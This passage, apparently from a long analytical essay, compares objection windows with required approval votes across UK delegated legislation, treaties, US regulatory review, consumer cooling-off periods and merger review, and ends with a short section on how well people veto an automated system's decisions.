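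In the Hansard Society's list, Fox and Fowler count six instruments annulled by MPs: four in 1951, one in 1953 and the last in 1979. The 2002 answer also has six Commons motions for annulment, but only those of 1953 and 1979 appear in both lists. The officials seem to have missed the four from 1951. Fox and Fowler leave out one from 1970, two from 1975 and one from 1977. They may have left out the two from 1975 because these were the government's own motions, but that doesn't explain the other two omissions. If every entry in both lists is genuine, MPs have annulled ten instruments.

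The totals are easier to reconcile. Mitchell's *The dangers of delegated legislation* repeats a figure from a 2016 lecture by Igor Judge, the former Lord Chief Justice, who said that Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950. The Hansard Society counts 16, with 11 rejected by the Commons and five by the Lords. Mitchell counts six for the Lords, apparently because he includes a 2015 dispute over tax credits. The Society also says that the Commons has rejected none since 1979. The 2002 answer records that MPs disapproved immigration rules in 1982 and refused a draft railway order in 1996, but immigration rules aren't statutory instruments, and the railway vote took place under a separate transport law.

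The British tax credits case shows how requiring a yes vote can give opponents more power. The government wanted to cut the credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid families, through an instrument that needed approval from both houses. According to *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the Lords Constitution Committee, peers voted to delay considering it until the government had commissioned an independent analysis and drawn up help for the people affected. Although the Lords hadn't rejected the instrument, the government postponed the cuts and then abandoned them. Under the negative procedure, the cuts would have gone ahead unless peers annulled them outright, which many peers think an unelected house should do only in exceptional circumstances.

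The government responded by asking Lord Strathclyde to review the Lords' powers. He recommended letting the Commons override the Lords on statutory instruments. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2016) objected that this would encourage ministers to put more of their policies into instruments, and that one defeat was a poor reason to change the whole system. The recommendation did not become law. UK Parliament's *Delegated legislation*, the guide to procedure in the Lords, says that an instrument the Lords has rejected can't take effect even if the Commons has approved it.

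Most attempts since then have failed. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine motions against draft affirmative instruments that peers rejected between December 2018 and July 2025. In February 2026 they rejected another, on regulations under a law against disruptive protest, by 295 votes to 62 (Church in Parliament, *Votes*, 2026). Jenny Jones' *Our right to strike and the Lords right to block* (2023), a page on the Green peer's website, says that the Lords had voted on 110 such "fatal" motions since 1950. At most six of them succeeded, or about 5%.

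MPs reject proposals even less often. UK Parliament's *Instrument approved (House of Commons)*, a page in its database of parliamentary business, listed 2,138 affirmative instruments that the Commons had approved by 25 November 2026. The matching page, *Instrument rejected (House of Commons)*, lists none.

### Comparing the rates

The well-known rejection rate of 17 in 170,000, or 0.01%, is too low, because most statutory instruments never go through either procedure. The Constitution Committee says that ministers and others made between 3,000 and 3,500 a year up to 2015, and Parliament could scrutinise about 1,200 of them. If that proportion held throughout, Parliament rejected nearly 0.03% of the instruments it could have rejected.

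The session figures in two written answers from the 1980s, Hansard's *Statutory Instruments* and a Hansard answer from 1985, add up to about 2,180 affirmative instruments and 12,200 negative ones between 1966 and 1984. Excluding the government's own motions and the immigration rules, the 2002 list has two refusals of affirmative instruments in those years (0.09%) and four successful objections to negative ones (0.03%).

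On these figures, an affirmative instrument was about three times as likely to fail as a negative one, but with so few refusals the ratio means little. One fewer affirmative refusal would halve the rate for affirmative instruments. If Fox and Fowler are right to leave out the annulments of 1970 and 1977, only two objections count, and the rate for negative instruments would also halve, to less than 0.02%.

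A bigger problem is that Parliament doesn't assign instruments to the two procedures at random. It generally requires approval for the more important powers, such as those that let ministers change an Act, and leaves fees and technical updates to the negative procedure. More people would oppose the important instruments under any procedure. We would therefore expect a slightly higher failure rate for affirmative instruments even if requiring a yes vote made no difference.

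The affirmative procedure might also stop drafts before a vote. The government has withdrawn 149 instruments from the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Instrument withdrawn from the House of Commons (House of Commons)*. Most were probably withdrawn for correction. In *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, England (2024) found that the government presented six of the seven instruments withdrawn in the 2023-24 session again. If one in seven of the 149 were never presented again, that would be about 21 drafts, equal to 1% of those that MPs approved but still many more than either house voted down.

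### What does a vote add if it never fails?

A required vote makes a minister explain a rule and answer questions about it in public, and it lets opponents put their names on record. When MPs want a recorded vote on approving an instrument late in the day, the Commons postpones it to the following Wednesday, and UK Parliament's *Decision on motion to approve the instrument deferred (House of Commons)* lists 143 of these postponements. UK Parliament lists only 12 prayers (motions to annul an instrument) that the Commons has rejected, including one against cuts to winter fuel payments for pensioners, out of a database with 3,911 negative instruments. Affirmative instruments are more controversial on average, which may explain some of the difference, but their opponents also don't have to ask the government for a vote.

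The debates are often perfunctory. England counted the debates in the first six months of the 2023–24 session and found that MPs debated 154 instruments in small temporary committees and only six approval motions in the main chamber. The government's and opposition's party managers effectively choose each committee's 16 to 18 members. At the end of the debate, the members vote on whether they have "considered" the instrument. The instrument can proceed even if they vote no, according to UK Parliament's *Motion to consider the instrument approved (House of Commons)*. As Fowler points out, a member who wants to vote against the instrument therefore has to deny having considered it. The whole house then decides on approval.

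Peers who gave evidence to the Constitution Committee strongly criticised this. Lord Hope, a former judge, called many of the debates "empty shadowboxing", because the government won't change an instrument whatever members say. The committee concluded that without a real risk of defeat or any power to amend, Parliament was doing little more than "rubber-stamping".

The Hansard Society's researchers have evidence that members take more trouble over instruments they have chosen to debate. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, measured every debate on delegated legislation in the 2019–21 session. The median debate lasted:

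| | Negative instruments | Affirmative instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Commons | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Lords | 76 minutes | 46 minutes |

In the Commons, 37 debates on affirmative instruments lasted ten minutes or less, while the shortest on a negative instrument lasted about 25. Vangimalla and West acknowledge that length is a crude measure of scrutiny, but the gap is wide. The Lords showed a similar pattern in the earlier sessions from 2004 to 2015, when motions to annul took an average of 54 minutes each, compared with about 25 for motions to approve, even when the latter figure includes all the time peers spent on instruments in a separate committee.

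Negative instruments still get less debating time on average. MPs debated eight of the 904 that the government presented in 2019–21. At 70 minutes each, that comes to about 37 seconds per negative instrument. The same pattern held in 1977–78, when MPs spent an average of 35 minutes on each affirmative instrument and 47 seconds on each negative one. A required vote spreads members' attention over many instruments, including dull ones, while an objection window concentrates it on a few. The window seems a better use of members' time if they can get a debate when they want one, but in the Commons they often can't.

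The Hansard Society wants members of both houses to choose which instruments need a yes vote. Today the Act that created the power fixes the procedure, sometimes decades before a minister uses that power for something controversial. Under the scheme Fowler describes, a joint committee would sort instruments as they arrive. Most would need no further scrutiny. Permanent committees would question ministers about the rest, which would then need active approval. MPs could propose amendments to the approval motion.

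Parliament tried part of this idea for its Brexit legislation. From 2018, a committee in each house could recommend moving an instrument from the negative to the affirmative procedure. The government could refuse but had to explain why. By mid-November, the Lords committee had recommended the change for six of 61 instruments and the Commons committee for 11 of 68, with a lot of overlap. The government had accepted ten of the 17 recommendations and had not yet answered the others.

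Governments are less willing to accept a requirement for a yes vote when they are writing the Act. In November 2025 the Lords wanted an amendment requiring both houses to approve new regulations that set which planning applications councillors decide. The Commons rejected it by 257 votes to 128, according to Beyond the Vote's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025).

### Treaties in Britain and the United States

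The UK Parliament approves treaties by silence. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government presents a treaty to Parliament and may ratify it unless either house votes against it within 21 sitting days. If the Lords objects, a minister can go ahead after publishing a statement of reasons. If the Commons objects, the minister's statement starts another 21 sitting days in which MPs can object again, so a majority that kept objecting could delay a treaty indefinitely. UK Parliament notes that ministers can also skip the objection window in "exceptional circumstances", which the Act leaves undefined, unless either house has already voted against the treaty.

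Hardly any UK treaty meets resistance in Parliament. UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lists 307 treaties, and the government has become free to ratify at least 278 of them. Parliament records only two Lords votes on whether to object. In January 2024 peers resolved that the government should not ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda until the protections in it were working, but the government ratified it three months later. In 2025 peers voted down a motion against the agreement giving Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos Islands. Afterwards, PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* called Britain an international outlier.

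Parliament has more control when a treaty requires a change in British law, because the government then needs Parliament to pass a bill. It had even more control over the agreement on leaving the EU. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* describes the 2010 procedure as "notable mainly for not involving a vote", but for this agreement Parliament had added a requirement that the Commons give its approval before ratification. MPs refused three times in early 2019. Theresa May resigned as prime minister, and her successor renegotiated the agreement.

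The Commons' rejection of Theresa May's Brexit withdrawal agreement is the clearest British case of a required vote stopping a proposal. It is less clear whether the same MPs would have stopped it under the 2010 Act. They had enough votes, since they first defeated the agreement by 230. But they would have needed the government or a sympathetic Speaker to give them time for a vote within 21 sitting days, and again each time a minister insisted on ratifying it. Under the approval requirement, May had to bring the agreement to the Commons herself. She had also lost her majority at the 2017 election, unlike most of the governments whose instruments pass so easily.

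American presidents are in May's position more often, because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty and a president's party very rarely has that many seats. Even so, the Senate has approved more than 1,500 treaties and voted down only about 20. Some of those defeats came from the high threshold rather than the requirement to vote. In 2012, for example, senators voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on disability rights, five votes short of two thirds.

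Many more treaties fail because the Senate doesn't vote, so their opponents have rarely had to defend a no vote. A treaty doesn't lapse when a new Congress begins, so it can wait in committee indefinitely, and Senate leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose. The convention against genocide waited from 1949 to 1986. An international labour convention on the right to join a union has been waiting since 1949, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties since 1971, and the UN convention on discrimination against women since 1980.

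A count of rejections misses proposals that are blocked by inaction. Under the British rule, a treaty goes through if Parliament does nothing for 21 sitting days, while in the US Senate, inaction has kept treaties from being ratified for decades. Governments' slowness also held up the IMO's early amendments, which needed explicit acceptance. The treaties waiting in the Senate don't show how much the US has stayed out of, however, because presidents conclude more than nine in ten international agreements without the Senate's treaty procedure, either under their own powers or with authority from an ordinary law. The difficulty of getting the Senate's consent seems to have led presidents to use these other routes for many agreements.

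### Should silence kill a costly rule?

The REINS Act, a bill that US Republicans have promoted since about 2009, would require explicit approval for major regulations, as the Constitution does for treaties. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule takes effect unless Congress disapproves it. Under the REINS Act, it would take effect only if both chambers passed a resolution approving it within 70 session days and the president signed it. The chambers could not amend the resolution, and the president could put an urgent rule into force for 90 days in the meantime. The House passed versions of the bill five times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate did not pass any of them.

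At present, opponents of a rule have to get a disapproval through both chambers and past the president. Under REINS, either chamber could block a major rule by doing nothing. This would restore much of the single-chamber veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. Supporters answer that the bill avoids the problem in *Chadha* because no major rule would change anyone's legal rights until both chambers and the president had acted.

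Supporters of a required vote also argue that politicians should have to vote for expensive rules because voters can't remove the officials who write them. The British record gives some reason to doubt that having to vote would make members of Congress study each rule closely. But it would show which members supported a rule, and a Congress that the president's party doesn't control would be much more willing than the Commons to reject one.

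Opponents argue that Congress doesn't have time to vote on every major rule. Agencies issued about 115 major rules a year under Joe Biden, while Congress passed 72 laws in total in 2025. Approval resolutions would be short, and Congress could probably pass many of them quickly when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. With divided control, a chamber could block a rule by not voting on it, without saying what was wrong with it. This would also apply to major rules that cut regulation, since an agency has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one. REINS would therefore protect whatever rules were already in force, which isn't always what its supporters want.

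Florida has had a law of this kind since November 2010, when the legislature overrode Governor Charlie Crist's veto. If an agency estimates that a rule will cost businesses more than $1 million in total over five years, or do comparable harm to growth, jobs or competitiveness, the rule can't take effect until the legislature ratifies it. This threshold is far below the federal one of $100 million a year. Wisconsin adopted a similar requirement in 2017 for rules costing more than $10 million over two years.

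Florida's legislature does ratify expensive rules when it has a strong reason to. After Hurricane Irma cut the power to a nursing home in 2017 and 12 residents died, agencies required nursing homes and assisted living facilities to install backup power, and legislators ratified the rules the next year. Legislators have also waived the ratification requirement, as they did in 2012 for the state's new limits on nutrient pollution in water, partly because Florida wanted its own limits to replace federal ones.

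These cases can't show how many rules the law has prevented. An agency that expects difficulty getting a rule approved can drop it, or trim it until the estimated cost is under $1 million, and in either case there is no refusal to count. Comparing the number of rules before and after 2010 wouldn't isolate the law's effect either, because a new governor, Rick Scott, took office in January 2011 and immediately froze new rules. A better test would be to check whether unusually many rules have cost estimates just below $1 million, as they should if the law had a large effect, although some of these might be unchanged rules with more optimistic estimates.

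## What does a low rate of objection show?

By itself, a low rate of objection shows only that objectors stopped few proposals. Congress has struck down about 0.04% of agency rules, the EU's legislators blocked about 1.5% of delegated acts up to 2017, and the UK Parliament has rejected nearly 0.03% of the instruments it could have rejected. We would expect rates like these if proposers took care to send only texts that nobody would mind, but also if hardly anybody read the texts.

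Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, has studied the same problem on a smaller scale. Many American laws let consumers cancel certain purchases within a cooling-off period, typically three days, but few do. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), he said that businesses might be offering better deals because customers could back out, or that the right might be "just not doing any good".

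Offering better deals for this reason would be anticipatory adjustment, which means changing or dropping a proposal because the proposer expects an objection. If proposers do this, an objection window can be useful even when nobody objects, and removing it would make proposals worse. The rival explanation is inaction, meaning that people who would want to object don't notice the proposal, don't understand it, or don't think objecting is worth the trouble. In that case, their silence makes proposals look more popular than they are.

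### Why full control and no control can look the same

Political scientists faced this problem around 1980, when they debated whether Congress controlled federal agencies. Members of Congress held few hearings on the agencies, spent little time on agency budgets and appointments, and often knew little about the agencies' work. Many observers concluded that the agencies largely did as they liked.

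Weingast and Moran's short 1982 essay *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* replied that a Congress in full control could look just as idle. Committees can reward an obedient agency with money, influence who runs it, and follow its work through informal contacts between staff. Hearings and investigations take a lot of time, so committees can save them for agencies that disobey. The essay calls this threat the "club behind the door", and the better it works, the less often Congress has to carry it out. A shortage of hearings is therefore consistent with both theories.

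Weingast and Moran looked instead at whether an agency's decisions changed with the preferences of the people who could punish it. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law and had a reputation in the late 1970s for being out of control. They measured senators' preferences by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives members of Congress. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Their data on the agency's cases covered 1964 to 1976. When the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses.

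Their account also offers a reason why senators publicly attacked the FTC in 1979 and Congress halted its most controversial investigations over the next two years. Only two of the subcommittee's 14 members from 1976 were still on it in 1977. Its average rating then fell from 57 to 26 by 1979, while the whole Senate's average fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted, and it had too many cases under way to change course quickly for the new one.

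Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, set out the test more formally, comparing a theory in which agencies act independently with one in which Congress controls them. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The president appoints the commissioners, and public opinion on consumer protection was also changing, so the agency and the subcommittee may both have been responding to something else. But the method seems right. If the number of punishments can't distinguish control from neglect, it makes sense to check whether proposals change when the potential objectors change.

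Congress may also be able to control agencies without looking at most of what they do. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which members look for misbehaviour, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for the people affected to complain. McCubbins later explained in *Abdication or Delegation?* that waiting suits politicians because it takes less of their time, the complaints concern things their constituents care about, and members can claim credit for fixing the problems. American law makes complaining easier by requiring agencies to announce that they are considering an issue, take comments and justify their decisions.

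If this system works, silence is fairly good evidence that no organised group objects strongly, but weaker evidence about everyone else. A rule that costs one industry $50 million will probably produce letters within days, but may produce none if the same cost is spread over 50 million people at a dollar each. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the groups raising the alarm have a stake in the decision, so Congress can't simply believe them. In the model she discusses, an organised group already has the expertise to judge a proposal's effects, while an unorganised one has to spend money to find out. McCubbins adds that members of Congress don't suffer politically when scattered groups stay out of the process, because such groups are unlikely to matter at elections.

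The threat of an objection also has to be believable. McCubbins notes that an agency may only need to please the president or one chamber to keep its policy, so officials writing a rule in the middle of a president's term have little to fear from the Congressional Review Act. Even when the Biden administration rushed to finish important rules early in 2024, it didn't have to change their content.

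Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do. Oversight in general, including hearings and budget threats, could have this effect even if a particular objection window has very little.

### Ten objections to 10,000 proposals

Suppose an objection window covers 10,000 proposals and people object to 10 of them, a rate of 0.1%. Call a proposal bad if the people entitled to object would do so after studying it properly. If nobody objects to good proposals, the expected number of objections is the number of bad proposals times the chance that a bad one draws an objection. The 10 objections could therefore come from 10 bad proposals that all drew objections, or from 1,000 bad proposals of which only 1% did.

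| Bad proposals | Chance that a bad one draws an objection | Objections | Bad proposals that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |

We can't determine from the objection rate which row applies. Some objections may also have been to good proposals. If there were 1,000 bad proposals and only five of the 10 objections were to bad ones, 995 bad proposals went through.

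A bad proposal draws an objection only if somebody notices it, understands what is wrong with it and acts before the deadline. Suppose that someone entitled to object notices 20% of bad proposals, understands the problem in 25% of those, and acts on 20% of the ones they understand. The chance that they object to a bad proposal is then 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 1%, which is the bottom row of the table. Someone with these rates isn't unusually negligent for a busy person with a lot to read.

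Having more potential objectors makes a bad text more likely to be blocked if they review it independently. If one objection is enough to block a text, and each of NATO's 32 allies independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a bad one, the chance that it is blocked is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. But if they all rely on the same summary, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the chance could stay much closer to 10%.

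A high objection threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose each of the EU's 27 governments independently has an even chance of opposing a delegated act. At least 20 must object to block it, and that many would object only about 1% of the time, even ignoring the population requirement. Nearly every act would go through, although on average half of the governments opposed each one.

The chance of an objection also affects how much proposers adjust their proposals. Let *p* be the chance that a bad proposal draws an objection, *g* the proposer's gain if it goes through, and *c* the proposer's loss if someone objects. A proposer who cares only about gains and losses will try the bad proposal when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*. If *p* is 50%, the proposer holds back when the loss is greater than the gain. If *p* is 1%, the proposer holds back only when the loss is more than 99 times the gain.

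Anticipatory adjustment can therefore explain a low objection rate only if bad proposals would be quite likely to draw objections, or if even an occasional objection would do the proposer serious harm. The second condition may hold for the European Commission, which depends on Parliament's goodwill, but it is much less plausible for a salesman who loses one sale.

### How often people leave a default alone

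Research on defaults gives some idea of how much silence can come from inaction. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k) pension plan, which staff previously had to join themselves. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new hires.

Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's finding that the "vast majority" of participants kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, but only a tiny fraction of employees who had to choose for themselves picked both. By counting objections, the company could have concluded that its default suited nearly everyone. Madrian and Shea's simulations suggested that after a few years, total savings might even be lower than under the old system, presumably because some people who would have chosen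 to save more stayed at the default rate.

It can help to compare silence with what similar people choose when they have to answer. Johnson and Goldstein did this for organ donation in an online experiment, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* The share who ended up as donors was 42% among people asked whether they would opt in, 82% among those asked whether they would opt out, and 79% among those who had to choose without a default.

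Silence was quite a good guide to people's wishes in the opt-out version of the experiment, where 18% refused, close to the 21% who refused when they had to choose. But everyone in the experiment had the question in front of them and could refuse with almost no effort.

Real defaults often lack these advantages. Johnson and Goldstein also compared rates of consent to organ donation in European countries. Where people had to opt in, consent was 4.25% in Denmark and 12% in Germany. In Austria, where people had to opt out, it was 99.98%, so about two Austrians in 10,000 had objected. Austrians and Germans are unlikely to differ this much in how they feel about donating organs, so probably few people in either country ever got round to the question. Galbraith found a similar pattern in how governments treat the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

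Presuming consent can make people donors on paper much more easily than it can increase the number of transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, describes presumed consent as one of many factors that affect how many organs people donate, and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

Researchers disagree about how large such effects usually are. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how people see a choice but leave their options open. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with larger effects from changing the structure of a choice, such as its default, than from giving people information. In reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) argued that studies finding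 an effect were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, it estimated an average effect close to zero (0.04).

This is a strong objection to claims about nudges in general, but a weaker one to claims about default effects. Maier and colleagues also found that results varied a lot, so some nudges could work well even if the average one doesn't, and the pension and organ donation effects are too large to disappear with a modest correction. But researchers remember these cases partly because the effects were so large, so it would be a mistake to assume that every default has as much influence.

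### When hardly anybody cancels

Cooling-off periods are closer to an objection window in politics, because they give people a few days to stop something specific. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a telephone survey of American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors and gyms. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses in 2010. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel.

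Of the businesses that gave notice, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that 10% or more of their customers cancelled. For comparison, Sovern reports that goods returned to American shops in 2012 amounted to nearly 9% of sales, although this includes unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns.

Of the sellers who gave only written notice of the right to cancel, 53% said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers in person. One seller who avoided the subject explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". If the silent customers had all read the notice and been content, a spoken reminder should have made little difference. Some customers who received only written notice therefore probably stayed silent because they didn't know about the right, or felt awkward about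 using it when the seller hadn't mentioned it.

The sellers chose whether to mention the right, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, and those who mentioned it may also have been more willing to let people cancel. Sovern acknowledges that the sellers who agreed to talk may have been unusually conscientious, and that they may have misremembered how many customers cancelled. Even among sellers who told customers about the right, 57% reported that fewer than 1% cancelled, so customers' ignorance of the right can't fully explain the low rate.

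Two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981 suggest other reasons why people may not object. One interviewed more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something from a door-to-door seller, at a sales party or at work. None of them had used the FTC's three-day right to cancel, though 43% mentioned it without prompting. Most were happy with their purchases, with 78% saying they were very satisfied. But 82% said the goods had arrived after the three days were over, so most of these customers had to decide whether to cancel before they could see what they were getting.

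Only 28 customers in the survey were clearly less than satisfied, and most of them did nothing. When the interviewers asked why, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, 27% thought complaining would do no good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson and 19% found it too much trouble. The percentages are rough with so few people, but the answers show how someone can notice a problem, understand it and still not act.

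The other survey covered 112 executives of direct-selling companies. Of the companies with a refund policy, 71% gave customers more than three days or set no limit. Their customers had little reason to use the legal right because the company's own policy was better. A low objection rate can therefore also mean that people are objecting in another way, much as governments raise objections to delegated acts in expert groups before the Council's window opens.

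Evidence from the FTC's hearings before it adopted its rule gives a rough idea of how many bad deals drew a timely objection. A Michigan consumer agency had received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales when the state already had a cooling-off law. Only seven of the customers, about 10%, had asked the seller within three business days to cancel. The true share of bad deals that drew a timely objection was probably higher, because customers whose sellers let them cancel would have had no reason to complain to the agency.

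Delay can also make people less willing to object, because they become attached to what they have. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten in each group refused, although they had received the items at random. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes research at Deakin University in Australia in which customers with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask if they still wanted to opt in.

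Some evidence suggests that sellers adjusted. Officials in several states told the FTC that complaints had dropped sharply after their cooling-off laws took effect, and one from Utah said that many disreputable dealers had left the state or improved their methods. These were impressions rather than careful measurements. A witness from a direct-selling company testified at the same hearings that dishonest firms could tolerate occasional cancellations because they faced no penalty for them. In the earlier formula, both *p* and *c* were low.

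Sovern also asked businesses how much the right to cancel had cost them, and more than four fifths of those that answered said it had cost little or nothing. This suggests that few of them had to change how they sold things, though the right was about 40 years old by then and they might have made any changes long before. On balance, the evidence on cooling-off periods favours inaction as the explanation for low cancellation rates, partly because so many of the periods ended before customers had seen the goods.

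### When a reviewer has to look

Deterrence is a more plausible explanation for a low rate of objection in US merger review, because specialists examine each proposal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The basic threshold, which the FTC adjusts every year, rose to a deal value of $126.4 million in February 2025, and there are various exceptions. After notifying the agencies, the companies usually have to wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing by then, the companies can complete the deal.

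An agency with concerns can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then have to wait until both have substantially complied, and normally another 30 days. An agency that still wants to stop the deal has to sue. Before the Act, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often completed mergers before the agencies had time to consider them, and courts were reluctant to undo them.

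In the year to September 2025, companies reported 1,944 deals for which the agencies could have issued a second request. The agencies opened initial investigations into 189 of them (9.7%) and issued second requests for 41 (2.1%). The share receiving second requests has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% for the past ten years.

The agencies also reported taking action against 18 deals during the year.

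| Result | FTC | Justice Department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency sued without a settlement in place | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Companies agreed to a formal settlement | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Companies dropped the deal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Companies restructured the deal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Companies had reported 16 of the 18 deals under the Act, and those 16 are 0.8% of the 1,944. We can't say that 18 of the 41 second requests led to action, because many investigations start in one year and end in another, and two of the 18 deals were never reported. The year before, there were 59 second requests and, by the FTC's count, 32 actions. The two years together had 100 second requests and 50 actions so, as a rough guess, perhaps half of second requests lead to some kind of action.

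The outcomes of the others are often unclear. *Agency Time Report* (2026), from Akin Gump, a law firm that tracks merger reviews, says that the agencies issued formal statements on only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025.

Counting only the five contested lawsuits would miss most of the agencies' effect, since companies settled, dropped or restructured the other 13 deals without such a lawsuit. Two of the five lawsuits also led to settlements later. In one, UnitedHealth agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice locations so that it could buy a rival, Amedisys. Companies made these changes late, after the agencies had started asking questions. The report can't count the mergers that companies never proposed because their lawyers advised against it.

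Companies have good reason to take this threat seriously. The agencies issued second requests for only 2.1% of deals overall, but for four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion, or 21%, and for none of the 61 worth less than $150 million. An investigation also delays a deal by months and may end with its collapse. Both *p* and *c* are therefore far higher for a very large merger than for a door-to-door sale, and companies probably plan around them.

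### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could detect adjustment by comparing early drafts with the proposals that enter the objection window. If proposers adjust, they should remove things that likely objectors dislike, or withdraw whole proposals. This comparison is possible for delegated acts because the European Commission already publishes many drafts for comment. A change between drafts doesn't prove adjustment by itself, because officials also correct mistakes and respond to experts who have no power to object. There would be stronger evidence if the Commission gave way to Parliament more often on delegated acts, which Parliament can block, than on similar implementing acts, where Parliament's objections aren't binding.

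Independent reviewers could also examine a random sample of the proposals that nobody opposed. In the example with 10 objections among 10,000 proposals, 9,990 went through. If 990 of these were bad, a random sample of 300 should contain about 30 bad ones. If the reviewers found none in 300, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unopposed proposals were bad, though up to about 100 still could be. A sample of 30 would be too small to support the same conclusion.

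Deciding which proposals are bad is difficult, because an outside expert might dislike proposals that the people entitled to object would accept. It would be better to give some of those people each sampled proposal, with enough time and a plain explanation, and ask whether they would have objected. The organisers should mix in some proposals that did draw objections, without saying which, to check that the reviewers can recognise a bad one. They should also report results separately for each subject, because proposers may take care over the few subjects that objectors watch and little over the rest.

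An institution could also test why objections are rare by changing the window itself, for example by improving its notices without warning proposers. Objections should rise if people had been missing bad proposals, and barely change if there were few to miss. Sovern's comparison of spoken and written notice suggests that people do miss things, but an institution would get better evidence by choosing at random which proposals get the improved notice. It should look at the first few months separately, because proposers who learn about the change may adjust, and objections could then fall again.

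The effects of lengthening the window or lowering the objection threshold are harder to interpret. More objections might show that people had lacked the time or the votes to stop bad proposals, but a lower threshold also lets a smaller minority block proposals that most people want. The content of later proposals would be more informative than the number of objections. If proposals moved towards what the newly powerful objectors wanted, this would be good evidence that proposers adjust to the objections they expect.

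Removing an objection window gives a cleaner test of deterrence. The United States did this for smaller mergers in 2001, when it raised the main reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. This is strong evidence that notification had been deterring companies from proposing such mergers. Counting second requests could not have revealed that effect. Some of the extra mergers may have been harmless or even useful, so the finding doesn't show that the agencies had been deterring only bad ones. The window also had full-time reviewers, and we shouldn't expect the same effect where the people entitled to object have other jobs and no duty to look.

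## How well do people use a veto over a machine's decision?

People often miss a machine's mistakes, whether the machine waits for their approval or gives them a limited time to veto. In a 2026 test by the AI company Anthropic, 1,053 paid software testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and about 86% of them approved it. The experiments that compare the two designs directly are small, and their results conflict on which is better.

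### The levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share control of an undersea vehicle. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The table shows the middle of the scale, based on the version in Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones. The last column, added here, shows what happens if the person doesn't respond.

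| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The action has already happened |

Researchers who study how people work with machines call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. At level 5, a machine makes a proposal and a person must give affirmative consent. Level 6 gives the person a veto window, which is an objection window for stopping something an automated system has decided or agreed.

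Versions of the scale differ on how long the veto window should be. The version that Cummings and Mitchell use gives the person "a restricted time to veto". In the version in Reynolds's *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2009), the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". A five-second window could fit the first description but not the second.

As with the roaster's two letters, the choice between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the person doesn't answer. But having to answer may also make people look more carefully. The operators in these experiments were at their screens throughout, so the results mostly concern how carefully people look.

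### Pilots who had to say yes

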